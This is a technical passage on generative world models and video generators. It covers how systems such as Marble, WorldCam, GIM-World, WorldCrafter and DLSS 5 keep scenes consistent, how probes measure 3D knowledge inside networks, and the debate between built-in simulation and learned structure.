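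Showing how a candle has changed while off the screen is harder than remembering a view, because the model has to work out what happened in the meantime. A game engine stores the scene, but it must also keep running the candle's animation or physics while the candle is out of view, and some games stop doing this to save processing time.

To check whether the object comes back at all, Chen and colleagues run a program that looks for anything matching a written description of it. Their object reappearance score is

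score = (frames with the object found / frames after the return) × average confidence

If the program finds a mug in 20 of the 40 frames after the return, with an average confidence of 0.9, the score is 0.45. A different mug could get the same score, so the researchers also compare the object's appearance with the first frame and have an AI judge answer questions about each video. None of the ten models they tested could reliably keep track of objects that had left the view.

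A model can also score well by hardly moving the camera. If the mug never leaves the picture, the program finds it in every frame, and its appearance stays the same. Chen and colleagues warn about this especially for video generators that receive a picture and a text prompt but no separate camera instructions. They therefore measure how closely the camera's rotation follows the rotation in the original clip. Si and colleagues checked all 480 of their full walks for videos in which the camera had barely moved and found none.

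## Systems that store the scene and systems that only remember frames

Whether a system can show the same place twice depends largely on where it keeps its record of the scene. Suppose a user stands at the hall door of a generated kitchen and sees a blue kettle on a table. She walks round the house for a minute and comes back through the garden door on the opposite side of the kitchen. The kettle should still be on the table, but she should now see its other side. To draw it, the system needs a record of the kettle, a way to find that record among everything else from the past minute, and a way to work out how the kettle looks from the garden door. It also has to generate whatever the first view hid, such as a drawer on the far side of the table, and keep that drawer for her next visit.

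A game engine stores the scene as coordinates. Generative systems may keep a 3D scene, old frames labelled with their camera positions, or a learned memory without explicit geometry. Some combine these.

### Generating the scene once

World Labs' *Marble* (2025) describes a system that turns text, pictures, video or a rough 3D layout into a complete 3D world. Users can export the world as a mesh, a video or a set of Gaussian splats, which are soft-edged coloured blobs, each with a position, size, orientation and opacity. An ordinary renderer can draw a frame from the splats by projecting them onto the screen and blending them in order of depth.

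In an exported world, the kettle is a cluster of blobs at fixed coordinates, so the renderer can draw it from either door, as a game engine would. The drawer has coordinates too, because the system generated it with everything else before she started walking. All views of the kitchen are consistent because the renderer draws them from the same stored scene.

The heavy computation happens once, and the file doesn't grow during the walk. In the usual uncompressed format, each blob takes 59 numbers, most of which describe how its colour varies with the viewing direction. At four bytes per number, a million blobs take up 236 megabytes.

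The drawback is that these worlds are static. *Beyond Pixel Histories* (Garcin, Walker and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can walk around in them but can't do much else. The kitchen tap won't run unless a developer adds the water. The lighting is usually fixed as well, because standard splats combine the surface's colour and the light falling on it into a single stored colour. A highlight can move across the kettle as the user walks past, but otherwise the lighting has the same limits as baked light in a game.

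Mistakes in a stored scene also persist, like the extra faces on text-to-3D objects, but Marble users can edit the world. They can also supply separate pictures for the front and back of a room, so the system has less to invent.

Chai, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *Persistent Nature*, had already generated stored landscapes after training on about 57,000 single photographs with unknown camera positions. Their system keeps the terrain as a flat grid of learned numbers, much like a map. To find out what is at a point (x, y, z), it looks up the map at (x, z) and passes the result to a small network M together with the height y:

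colour, density = M(map(x, z), y)

The sky and the distant mountains are on a skydome, a panoramic picture wrapped around the scene. When the camera flew in a circle, the view at the end was the same as at the start. With an earlier system that predicted each view from the previous one, the terrain at the end was completely different. To let the camera fly beyond the edge of the map, the program generates neighbouring pieces and blends them together.

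The skydome picture depends only on the direction the camera points, so it shows no parallax, and a mountain painted on it never gets closer. Fine detail is also less stable than the terrain. Rendering in 3D took so much computation that the researchers trained the terrain generator on renders of 32 by 32 pixels, and a second network enlarges these to 256 by 256 and adds texture to each picture separately. To keep the texture from sticking to the screen, as it does in StyleGAN2, they attached the network's random noise to the ground.

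### Looking up old frames by camera position

World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) presents a model that generates new views of a scene from one or more pictures, without building a mesh or splats. Its attention layers turn each input frame into lists of numbers, called keys and values, which the model uses to generate later frames. World Labs calls the model a learned renderer. It learned from video how to render reflections and shadows, and it can redraw a Marble world with reflections added.

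The history of frames quickly grows too large to consult in full for every new frame. World Labs estimates that a naive design would have to generate more than 100,000 tokens a second for 4K video at 60 frames a second, or more than 360 million tokens an hour. *InSpatio-WorldFM* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that RTFM instead uses frames with known camera poses (positions and directions) as its spatial memory. World Labs says that the model runs at interactive speed on a single H100 chip and that its worlds persist however long a user stays. The paper notes that the company has published few technical details and no code, which makes the claim about persistence hard to check.

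Nam, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *WorldCam*, explain one such look-up in full. Their system converts each key press and mouse movement into a small camera motion, adds these up to track the camera's pose, and stores every generated latent with its pose. Before generating the next frames, it finds the stored latents whose cameras were closest to the current position. From these it keeps the four whose directions match best, according to

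match = trace(R_oldᵀ × R_new) = 1 + 2 cos θ

R_old and R_new are the rotation matrices of the two cameras, and θ is the angle between them. The match is 3 for the same direction, 1 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

This rule could fail in the kitchen. The only frames that show the kettle were taken from the hall door, on the far side of the room, with the camera facing the other way, so their match is −1. The frames from the user's last few steps in the garden were taken from closer, with the camera facing the right way, but they mostly show the outside of the house. The system would retrieve those and might draw a kitchen without a kettle.

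Nam and colleagues decided against choosing frames by how much their fields of view overlap, although it would help. The usual shortcut for estimating overlap assumes that everything is at the same depth, which works badly in narrow corridors, and an accurate calculation would need a depth map for every frame.

In their own test, the camera follows a path for 100 frames and returns the same way, so each view on the way back has an exact counterpart, unlike in the kitchen example. With retrieval by pose, the peak signal-to-noise ratio between matching frames was 16.4 decibels, compared with 15.8 for randomly chosen frames and 15.2 for the most recent ones. Retrieval by pose gave about 14 per cent less squared error than random choice, a modest gain for the easiest kind of return.

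WorldCam was also slow, taking 4.17 seconds to generate four frames on an H100. It would have to be about 21 times faster to run in real time at 20 frames a second. Nam and colleagues expect that distillation, which trains a model to generate in fewer steps, could provide much of that speedup. The training videos came from three shooting games with no other players or moving objects, so the results don't show how the method handles a scene that changes.

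World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), announced in September, also gives each input picture a position in 3D space. The company says Atlas can generate up to a minute of 1440p video with "pixel-perfect" camera control, and that the scene stays the same however often the user changes the camera path. It also says Atlas usually needs only two or three pictures to reproduce a real place faithfully, can use more than a hundred, and outperforms models built specifically for 3D reconstruction.

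These are the developer's own results. *WorldCrafter* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for 28 systems on ORBIA, a benchmark that tests whether a scene stays consistent as the camera explores it. The list includes Genie 3 but no World Labs system, so it can't show how Atlas compares.

A World Labs example shows how the input pictures limit what Atlas can reproduce. From a single ground-level photograph of a garden, Atlas generated an aerial view that got the garden right but invented the surroundings. Adding a second photograph corrected the cottage next door, and adding a third corrected the main house. Given only a photograph from the hall door, Atlas would have to invent the drawer. Like the back of the backpack in the earlier example, the drawer could then change between visits, unless the generated view of it becomes part of the stored context. Atlas can also produce explicit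 3D output, so users don't have to rely on its frames alone.

Shen and colleagues combine stored frames with rough geometry in an open-source system inspired by RTFM. The system stores a point cloud, a set of coloured points at estimated positions in space. For each new view, a program draws the points from the requested viewpoint, and the model uses this drawing and fine detail from one reference frame to produce the finished picture. From the garden door, the points would put the kettle in the right place even if the reference frame showed it from a different side.

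When the researchers supplied both inputs from the start of training, the network learned to rely on the points and made little use of the reference frame. They therefore introduced the points gradually and hid them at random in later training. The finished system generates about 25 frames a second at 512 by 512 pixels on a data-centre chip, and 10 on an RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers.

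This system generates each frame independently, so errors don't pass from one frame to the next, but the picture jitters. A slower process produces the views used to build the point cloud beforehand, and the user can't walk beyond the area those views cover. Matrix-Game 3.5 also stores pieces of frames at 3D positions, and in the earlier tests it did much worse when it had generated those frames itself.

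### A learned memory of fixed size

A network can also compress old frames into a fixed set of numbers, none of which belongs to a particular frame or place. Because this set is limited, the network may fill it with colours and textures and keep little information about where things are.

Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Implicit Memory for Video World Models*, address this with an extra training task. Their system, GIM-World, compresses up to 200 old frames into a memory the size of 20. During training, a small additional network receives only this memory and the pose of one of the old cameras. It has to predict the features that VGGT, a network that estimates 3D structure, would extract from the frame taken there. The total loss is

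loss = error in the generated video + 0.05 × (1 − average similarity to VGGT's features)

A memory that has lost the layout of the kitchen would do badly at this. After training, the researchers remove VGGT and the extra network. Compressing the history then takes 0.26 per cent as long as running the video generator.

If the history contains more than 200 frames, a selection rule uses the cameras' positions, directions and times to choose which frames to keep, favoring those that best predict the ones it drops. After a minute in the garden, most of the recent frames show much the same lawn, so this rule should keep more frames of the kitchen than sampling at regular intervals would.

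Wei and colleagues tested the system on recordings from Unreal Engine. The model received roughly the first quarter of each three-minute clip and generated the rest from the player's actions. To score consistency, they used software to estimate the depth and camera pose for each generated frame, project points from one frame into another and back, and measure how far the points landed from where they started. The table shows the consistency scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and how closely the first-person frames matched the recording.

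| | Reprojection score, first person | Reprojection score, third person | Match with the recording (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIM-World | 81.7 | 87.1 | 13.4 |
| FramePack (compressed old frames) | 74.0 | 70.8 | 12.0 |
| Context-as-Memory (retrieved old frames) | 66.1 | 69.2 | 12.5 |
| Learned memory without the geometry task | 54.0 | 61.3 | 12.0 |

The researchers trained all four on the same video generator with the same data and the same memory budget, so the memory design probably accounts for most of the differences. The system in the last row also has a different architecture, but in a further test they changed only the extra task. Without it, GIM-World's first-person score fell from 81.7 to 58.8. When they used VGGT's features to train the video generator rather than the memory, the score was 63.4.

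The match with the recording is still poor. GIM-World's typical error per pixel is about a quarter of the full brightness range, and the geometry task hardly changed it. A high reprojection score means the generated frames agree with each other, but they could all show the wrong scene. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because the first quarter of the clip may not show all the scenery and a slightly misplaced camera changes many pixels.

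WorldCrafter instead takes its memory encoder from a network trained for novel view synthesis, which has to preserve both shape and appearance. Yu and colleagues argue that networks trained to estimate geometry tend to discard the appearance of surfaces. The encoder combines nine old frames into one representation. A second network receives four camera poses from the path ahead and extracts only the information needed for those views, using as many tokens as four frames would take. For the return to the kitchen, it would extract what is needed to show the table from the garden door.

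The nine frames are the latest one and eight that together cover as much as possible of the upcoming views. To choose the eight, the program places 1,000 points in front of each upcoming camera, at depths of up to 30 metres, and checks which were within each old camera's field of view. This can work in the kitchen, because a camera at the hall door has most of the room in its field of view even though it faces the other way. But the calculation doesn't account for walls, so a frame taken from the hall with the kitchen door shut would count just as much as one taken with it open.

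The researchers tested the design on 725 generated videos of 528 to 1,648 frames, in which the camera returned to earlier positions. They changed one part of the design at a time and compared the first view from each position with the view on return. The table shows the visual difference between the two views (LPIPS, where 0 means identical) and the average error in the camera's direction.

| | Visual difference on return | Camera direction error |
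|---|---|---|
| Full WorldCrafter | 0.255 | 13.5° |
| Frames chosen one by one for similarity | 0.296 | 14.7° |
| Encoder left unchanged in the final training stage | 0.305 | 15.4° |
| Memory not told the upcoming views | 0.333 | 18.3° |
| Four old frames instead of a learned memory | 0.497 | 26.5° |

The last change hurt WorldCrafter's performance by far the most. Without the learned memory, WorldCrafter did no better than Lyra 2.0, the strongest of the eight other systems compared, which scored 0.487. The learned memory also helped more when more time passed between the two visits.

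A faster version of WorldCrafter scored even better on return, at 0.186, but its camera was less accurate and its image quality was lower. Nam and colleagues warn that blurry pictures can score too well on measures like this one, so the faster version may not have a better memory.

On ORBIA, the fast version of WorldCrafter scored 84.8 for keeping content it had invented, such as the kitchen drawer. The next best system scored 70.3, and Genie 3 scored 54.4. WorldCrafter had an advantage over Genie 3 because it received the exact camera path, while Genie 3 accepts only movement commands.

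Running the memory takes 0.062 seconds for each 33-frame chunk of video, compared with about 1.35 seconds for systems that estimate depth and warp old frames to the new view. The fast version generates 16 frames a second on four graphics chips. But it fixes the camera path for a whole chunk at a time, so a user who changes direction may wait about two seconds before the picture responds.

Yu and colleagues report that the picture still drifts, so a place the user has already visited gradually changes. They also report that the nine chosen frames can miss a detail visible only from a narrow range of angles, such as a label on the back of the kettle.

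### A stored scene that keeps changing

None of these memories simulates what happens in the kitchen while the user is away. Garcin and colleagues built PERSIST to do this in worlds made of blocks, like those in Minecraft. It keeps a 48 × 48 × 48 grid of blocks centred on the player. One network predicts how the grid changes at each step, another tracks the camera, and a third turns the blocks in view into a picture. In one run, a cave filled with water while out of view, and the water later flowed down onto the player. Users can also edit the grid during a run, for example to add a tree.

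Twenty-eight people rated the generated videos from 1 to 5. PERSIST averaged 2.6 overall, compared with 1.9 for a model that used only recent frames and 1.5 for one that retrieved old frames by camera pose. The other two models were trained and tested on Minecraft, while PERSIST was tested on Luanti, a similar game, so the worlds were not the same.

PERSIST needs the exact contents of the grid during training. The researchers could read them out of Luanti, but ordinary video doesn't contain them. The grid also reaches only about 24 blocks from the player. If she walks 30 blocks from the kitchen, the kitchen is no longer in the grid, and the system may have to invent it again when she returns. The researchers suggest a larger 3D memory as future work. Errors also still build up, and Garcin and colleagues show visible glitches from a run of 2,000 steps.

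### Drawing over a game engine's picture

A system can also store the scene in a game engine and use a generative model only to improve the picture, as Nvidia's DLSS 5 does. The research paper *DLSS 5* describes a diffusion model that redraws each frame of a game in a single step. The model works directly on pixels, which avoids the loss of detail caused by a compressed latent grid. According to the paper, general-purpose generators are too slow for games and don't reliably preserve what the developers made.

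The model receives the frame the engine has just rendered, along with motion vectors, some information carried over from earlier frames, and settings chosen by the game's artists. A motion vector records how far the surface at a pixel has moved on the screen since the previous frame. In the earlier parallax example, the vector for the person 12 metres away would be 42 pixels to the left, which the engine can calculate exactly because it stores the person's position. The model can then move the skin detail it added to the previous frame by the same amount, instead of estimating the movement from the pictures.

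The engine's frame also shows where each object is, how large it looks and what it hides. NVIDIA says this frame determines what must stay the same, while the model adds more realistic lighting and materials.

Accounts differ on whether the model receives anything more. TweakTown's *DLSS 5 only takes 2D rendered frames and motion vectors as input* reports that Nvidia confirmed the two inputs in its title, which roughly match the paper's list. Jon Peddie Research writes that the inputs can also include depth, the direction each surface faces, and its colour without lighting. These extra inputs would matter most for lighting, because from a finished frame alone the model has to infer whether a dark patch on the wall is a shadow or a stain, which the unlit colour would largely settle.

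Developers can weaken the effect, adjust the colours or exempt particular objects. According to TweakTown, they can't retrain the model to suit a game's style, and critics compare the results to a beauty filter.

If the kitchen were part of a game with DLSS 5, the engine would redraw the kettle in the right place and at the right size from either door. The shine that DLSS 5 adds to its surface is less certain. NVIDIA describes the output as deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same picture. But those inputs include information from earlier frames, which would differ depending on whether the user had just come from the hall or the garden.

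## What generators know about 3D inside, and whether a world model needs built-in structure

Most of the tests so far judged a generator by its pictures. But a generator could draw the wrong door when a user looks back and still have computed the distance to the first door while it was on the screen. To check, researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. If a network learns three-dimensional structure from ordinary pictures and video, developers of world models have less reason to build that structure in.

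### How to read a network's activations

The standard method is probing. Researchers leave the trained network unchanged, run it on many pictures, and train a small separate model, the probe, to predict something such as depth from the activations. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum:

estimated depth = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

The h's are the activations for one patch of the picture, and the probe learns the weights w. If its estimates are accurate on new pictures, the activations contain information about depth.

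A good score can be misleading, however. The pixels of a photograph also contain information about depth, and a large network can extract it, so a powerful probe might do all the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect in a language model. They trained probes to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random label that the probe could only memorise. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

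selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A weighted-sum probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control task, a selectivity of 26. A more complex probe scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5, so it could have reached much of its accuracy by memorising words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that there is no good reason to penalise memorisation, and that a more complex probe gives a better picture of what a model has learned. The disagreement is partly about what to measure, since a complex probe shows how much information the activations contain, while a simple one shows how directly they encode it. Researchers studying images and video often run the same probe on a second network for comparison, such as one with random weights.

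Even a well-controlled probe can't show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the picture changes to match.

### Depth in an early image generator

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, did both with an early version of Stable Diffusion, which had been trained on flat pictures without depth labels. They generated 1,000 pictures, using 15 denoising steps for each, and kept 617 after removing any that were corrupted, offensive or without depth. They made the depth maps with MiDaS, a network that estimates depth from a single picture. They trained the probes, all weighted sums, on 246 of the pictures.

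After the last step, the probes' typical error in relative depth was 0.47, compared with 0.95 for probes on a copy of the network with random weights. The error was already down to 0.53 after five steps, when the picture still looked like noise to a person. In one example, a hotel room, a probe could recover the layout at step 5, while MiDaS failed on the unfinished picture until step 11. The diffusion network seems to work out the depth itself, because the same kind of probe did badly on the autoencoder's activations, with an error of 0.84 even after the last step.

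The researchers then shifted a picture's depth map by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction and adjusted the activations in the first three steps until the probes' output matched the shifted map. They kept the prompt and the starting noise the same. Over 1,855 such edits, the median difference between the requested depth map and the new picture's depth map was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original pictures. This reduction is good evidence that the network uses the depth information in its activations to arrange a scene.

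But the edit only slides the scene across the frame, like the shift directions in BigGAN, and doesn't require the network to show another side of anything. In a few other examples, the researchers inserted a second object into the depth map and moved it farther away. The new object looked more distant, and in one picture it was also smaller. But the researchers had already shrunk it in the depth map, so its smaller size doesn't show that the network applied the rule of perspective itself.

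### Matching two views of one object

A network that represents an object in three dimensions should also recognise the same point on it from two directions. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (El Banani, Raj and colleagues, 2024) tested this matching ability separately from depth in a range of image models, including Stable Diffusion and DINOv2, a network trained on pictures without labels.

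Stable Diffusion and DINOv2 both did well on depth. In photographs of rooms, probes had a typical error of 0.48 metres on Stable Diffusion, 0.33 metres on DINOv2 and 0.95 metres on CLIP. CLIP's depth maps mostly reflected rough rules, such as that the floor at the bottom of a picture is close.

To test matching, the researchers took two photographs of the same object and paired the patches with the most similar activations, without training a probe. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which both patches were close to the same point on the object, using each model's best layer.

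| Difference in viewing angle | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 91.2 | 90.6 |
| 30–60° | 58.9 | 69.3 |
| 60–90° | 25.7 | 45.9 |
| 90–120° | 11.1 | 32.0 |

The difficulty of the photographs can't explain all of Stable Diffusion's drop at wider angles. Any method should do worse as the angle between the two views grows, because the photographs share less of the surface, but Stable Diffusion fell from slightly ahead of DINOv2 to about a third of DINOv2's score.

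Stable Diffusion's mistakes on chairs suggest a reason. It usually matched a leg with a leg, but often with the wrong one. Its activations seem to combine the kind of part with its place in the picture, roughly "chair leg, on the right", and a different leg fits that description when the chair is seen from behind. El Banani and colleagues suspect a link with the Janus problem, because a network that represents an ear this way could use the same ear for two faces. A trained probe might have found a better way to match the patches, so the test doesn't prove that the information is missing.

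### What one photograph leaves open

No amount of training can recover some facts from a single photograph, because different scenes can produce exactly the same picture. By the earlier rule for perspective, a point appears at x' = fX/Z. If everything in the scene becomes s times as large and s times as far away, then

f × (sX) / (sZ) = fX / Z

and the picture doesn't change. A 1.8-metre person at 12 metres and a 90-centimetre doll at 6 metres are both 150 pixels tall with the lens used before.

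A single photograph doesn't determine the size, distance or colour of the objects in it. Each pixel fixes a direction from the camera, but the surface could be at any distance in that direction, so a flat painted backdrop can match a real street at every pixel. The brightness of a matt surface depends on its reflectance multiplied by the light falling on it, so a patch with a reflectance of 0.3 under a light of 100 looks the same as one with a reflectance of 0.6 under a light of 50. The photograph also contains no direct evidence of what is behind the objects.

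A photograph shows which objects hide others and, if the focal length is known, the angle between any two points. People and networks infer the rest from regularities, such as doors being about two metres high. El Banani and colleagues note that such regularities let a network learn real distances within one collection of photographs, but that it then performs poorly on other collections, partly because their cameras differ.

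A second picture from a known position can settle the distance. In the earlier parallax example, the camera moved half a metre to the right and the person moved about 42 pixels to the left. Rearranging the formula gives

Z = f × camera movement / shift = 1,000 × 0.5 / 41.7 = 12 metres

The doll at 6 metres would have moved 83 pixels. In an ordinary video, nobody has recorded the camera's movement, but software can work out the camera's path and the shape of a still scene together if it has enough matching points. It can't determine the overall scale from the frames alone, because a scene twice as large would give the same frames if the camera moved twice as far. *VG3R* (2026), a system that uses a video generator to reconstruct scenes, leaves this scale undetermined.

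The camera has to change position, not just turn. The matching points also have to stay still, or software has to model their movement. Even a perfect reconstruction covers only the surfaces the camera captured.

A large collection of single photographs can narrow down the possible 3D shapes if their subjects are alike, since one person's profile gives some evidence about the shape of another person's nose. EG3D learned heads and *Persistent Nature* learned landscapes this way, without several views of the same subject. The collection needs enough different views, which EG3D's mostly frontal photographs lacked.

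Training on video more directly encourages a model to learn depth. Parallax depends on distance, so a model that gets the depths right can predict the next frame more accurately.

### Geometry in video models

In *JOG3R*, an early probe of a video generator, Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2025) connected OpenSora to the part of a 3D reconstruction network that turns activations into shapes and camera positions. With OpenSora unchanged, the reconstructions were mediocre, and its videos looked smooth but were not consistent in 3D. Training OpenSora on video and 3D reconstruction together improved both the reconstructions and the videos' 3D consistency.

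Larger generators did much better in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (December 2025). Huang, Li and colleagues ran several models on real videos and trained a probe to recover the 3D position of each visible point and the camera's pose in four frames. They included DINOv2, which processes each frame separately, to show how much the probe could do without a video model. They also included Fast3R, a network trained specifically for 3D reconstruction. In the table, lower point errors and higher camera scores are better. Camera scores run from 0 to 1.

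| | Point error, objects | Camera score, objects | Point error, scenes | Camera score, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (single frames) | 0.56 | 0.51 | 2.81 | 0.25 |
| CogVideoX (video generator) | 0.49 | 0.57 | 1.75 | 0.49 |
| WAN2.1-14B (video generator) | 0.28 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.66 |
| Fast3R (3D reconstruction) | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.38 | 0.64 |

WAN2.1-14B came close to Fast3R on objects and beat it on larger scenes, despite having no training in 3D reconstruction. Fast3R had trained on the collection of objects but not on the collection of scenes, which may explain why it did worse on the scenes. The reference shapes came from VGGT, a reconstruction network that received every frame of the video, so the errors measure how far each model's output differs from VGGT's rather than from physical measurements.

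Model size alone doesn't explain the success. The 14-billion-parameter version of WAN had a 23 per cent lower point error than the 1.3-billion version, but it had also trained on additional high-quality video. The 5-billion-parameter version of CogVideoX had a slightly higher error than the 2-billion version.

This test used only real footage, whose geometry was already consistent. WAN2.1-14B can evidently represent the geometry of a filmed street, but the test can't show whether it would keep the geometry consistent in a street it generated.

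### Objects outside the frame

The probe in that study read only what the camera could see. *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models* (Yin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether activations indicate where an object is after it has left the frame. The study used ten models and recordings of real indoor scenes in which only the camera moved. The probe received the activations for a whole clip, along with a description, taken from the model's own activations, of an object that had been visible earlier. It had to give the object's direction from the final camera position.

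Fast3R had the smallest average error, 33 degrees, though some of the test scenes were in its training data. VideoMAE, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of videos, had an error of 36 degrees, and V-JEPA 2, which was trained to predict abstract features of video, had an error of 45. The video generators did worse, with errors of 56 degrees for MiniMax-H3, 62 for WAN and about 70 for CogVideoX and LingBot-video. Random directions would give an average error of 90 degrees.

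A probe can do better than random guessing without any memory of the object, because a room's layout suggests where things are likely to be. Yin and colleagues therefore compared results from the full clip with those from its last frame alone. The earlier frames reduced the error by about 10 degrees for V-JEPA 2 and WAN. For VideoMAE the reduction was only 2 degrees, too small to distinguish from chance, so the earlier frames may contribute little to its good score.

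These errors have a different cause from those that occur when an interactive world model loses old frames. Here the network received every frame that showed the object, but the object's position still could not be read accurately from its activations. Locating the object requires knowing how the camera has moved since those frames, and models whose activations gave a clearer indication of camera position tended to do better. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found information about the type of camera motion in all the video models it tested, but identifying a type of motion is easier than recovering an exact position.

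WAN's weak result doesn't contradict its strong one in the earlier study, because Yin and colleagues tested the version with 1.3 billion parameters, using different recordings and a different probe. Nobody seems to have run the hidden-object test on the larger version.

### A game engine in the head

The argument for building structure into a world model draws partly on research into how people predict physical events. In *Simulation as an Engine of Physical Scene Understanding* (2013), Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people whether towers of blocks would fall. They compared the answers with a computer model that runs a physics simulation several times, with small random changes to the positions of the blocks:

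estimated chance of falling = simulated towers that fall / number of simulations

If a tower falls in 7 of 10 simulations, the model gives it a 70 per cent chance of falling. Its judgments were similar to people's and included some of the same mistakes. Tomer Ullman and colleagues developed the comparison with games in *Mind Games* (2017). They suggested that the mind may use shortcuts like those in game engines, which often replace complicated shapes with simple ones and stop simulating objects at rest.

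If people do have a simulation program like this, it could explain how they predict what will happen in arrangements they have never seen, because the same program works for three blocks, thirty blocks or a tower on a boat. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* extends the approach to liquids, but leaves open whether people switch to another kind of reasoning when a simulation is too demanding.

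Similar answers don't prove that people use the same method. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* describes experiments in which people seemed to rely on quick but inflexible rules instead of simulation. *Life and Understanding* points out that Battaglia's model gets its physics from a ready-made software library, and questions what makes such a program like a brain. *When it all falls down* uses the term "mental physics engine" loosely, for a set of abilities that could come from simulation, rules or both.

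The evidence also concerns physical prediction more than appearance. A person can judge that a tower will fall without being able to redraw every block. Even if people do simulate, they may have learned to, so an AI model might learn to as well.

### World models written as programs

Some recent systems keep a scene in a program and use a video generator to draw it. *Programmable World Model* (2026) argues that training on video rewards a model for plausible frames but doesn't require it to keep a lasting record of what exists. The system therefore uses a small engine to store and update the world, and a video model only to draw the result.

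In *Oneira* (2026), a coding agent plans each interaction, and an engine carries it out and updates a table. The table lists every object's identity, position, size, orientation and current state, along with the ground a character can walk on. It can grow as the user meets new objects. The engine turns the table into rough images that guide the video generator.

A program can also keep facts that no frame has shown. Suppose a gate in a game opens only after the player has pulled two levers, and she has pulled one. The gate looks the same as before. A model that relies on frames has to keep track of the first pull and infer the rule, while a program stores the rule and the number of levers pulled. *WorldRuler* (2026) saves the rules, the state of the objects and the progress of each rule together, so all of them survive when a session stops and resumes.

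The drawback is that the program keeps only what it was designed to store. *Oneira*'s table doesn't store appearance, so the program preserves a mug's position, but the pattern on the mug depends on the video generator.

These systems also have to get the scene into the table. A game engine computes a frame R(S, C, L) from a scene, a camera and lights that its developers have supplied. Starting from a photograph means finding an S that fits the picture, and the engine offers no method for choosing among the many scenes that do. Its frames agree because programmers wrote it to draw them all from one scene, so if *Oneira*'s agent misjudges how far away an object is, the engine will consistently draw it in the wrong place.

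Battaglia's model avoided most of this problem because it started from the true positions of the blocks, with some random error added, and did not have to find them in an image. Its success therefore doesn't show that a system with a built-in engine would understand a new scene. Even a system that stores its world as a program may have to learn how to do that.

### The case for learning the structure

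The best-known argument against built-in structure comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton. Sutton argues that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built their own knowledge into their systems. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually overtook those systems. On this view, meshes and hand-written rules are the latest example of such built-in knowledge. World Labs gave a similar reason for avoiding explicit 3D in RTFM, arguing that hand-designed graphics methods don't scale easily with data and computing power.

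The available data supports this view, since video is plentiful while complete 3D scenes are scarce, expensive and seldom record how curtains move or milk spreads in coffee. WAN2.1-14B's result is also evidence that a model can learn a good deal of geometry without 3D training data. Huang and colleagues compared CogVideoX with Aether, a version of it trained further on 3D tasks. Aether's point error was lower on scenes (1.57 versus 1.75) but slightly higher on objects (0.50 versus 0.49). They suggest this is because Aether's extra training used mostly large synthetic scenes.

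A defender of built-in structure can reply that Sutton's lesson is about long-run trends and includes no date by which a learned model will overtake an engine. The perspective formula x' = fX/Z, unlike a chess expert's rules of thumb, is exact for an ideal camera. It also takes almost no computation, so a larger network can at best match it. Chess programs, similarly, still have the rules of the game built in. The case for learning is therefore strongest for finding the scene and predicting how it will change, because people can't write down exact rules for those tasks.

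Developers can also build the structure into the training but not the finished model, as with the extra geometry task that improved GIM-World's memory.

The choice also depends on what the simulated world is for. In a debate set out in Stanford's *Intro to Action-Conditioned Video Models* (2026) about spending ten years building a simulator to train AI agents, students weigh the cost of creating content, running the simulation and finding faults in the trained agents. An engine might be cheaper to run for a robot arm and a few boxes, while a learned model might be the only practical way to simulate a thousand different kitchens with running water.

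### Predicting states instead of pictures

Yann LeCun, who helped to develop modern neural networks for images, argues in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that a world model should predict an abstract description of what comes next instead of every pixel, which is what most video generators predict. When wind blows through a tree, nobody can predict the position of each leaf, and a driver doesn't need to. A model that has to draw the leaves uses much of its capacity on details that don't matter for deciding what to do.

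In this design, an encoder E turns the present frames x and the future frames y into lists of numbers, and a predictor P tries to get from one to the other, given an action a:

loss = distance between P(E(x), a) and E(y)

The encoder can omit the leaves if they are unpredictable. It could also reduce the loss to zero by producing the same numbers for every video, so training needs an extra measure to prevent this. V-JEPA 2 follows the same general approach.

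Tests of physical understanding don't clearly favour abstract prediction. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained weighted-sum probes to tell possible videos from impossible ones, such as ones where an object vanishes behind a screen. The probes were right 81 per cent of the time with the smaller WAN and 71 per cent with V-JEPA 2 (guessing would give 50). They did no better than guessing on the compressed video that the generators receive as input, so the information must become readable inside the generator. Learning to produce video can therefore give a model some of the abstract knowledge that LeCun wants.

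But the ranking may depend on the probe. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports that, on a different physics test, V-JEPA models scored 43 to 48 per cent with probes that took weighted sums and above 93 per cent with probes that could compare moments in time. The ranking also depends on the videos. In *What, Where, and How*, all the models were close to chance on IntPhys 2, a harder test with more varied scenes.

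Esmati and colleagues also disrupted WAN's layers one at a time while it generated videos. Plausible results depended most on layers among the first nine of 30, but the probes worked best around the 22nd. A layer where researchers can easily detect the physics may therefore not be the one that contributes most to producing it. This could be one reason a generator can produce impossible events even when it contains a signal for them.

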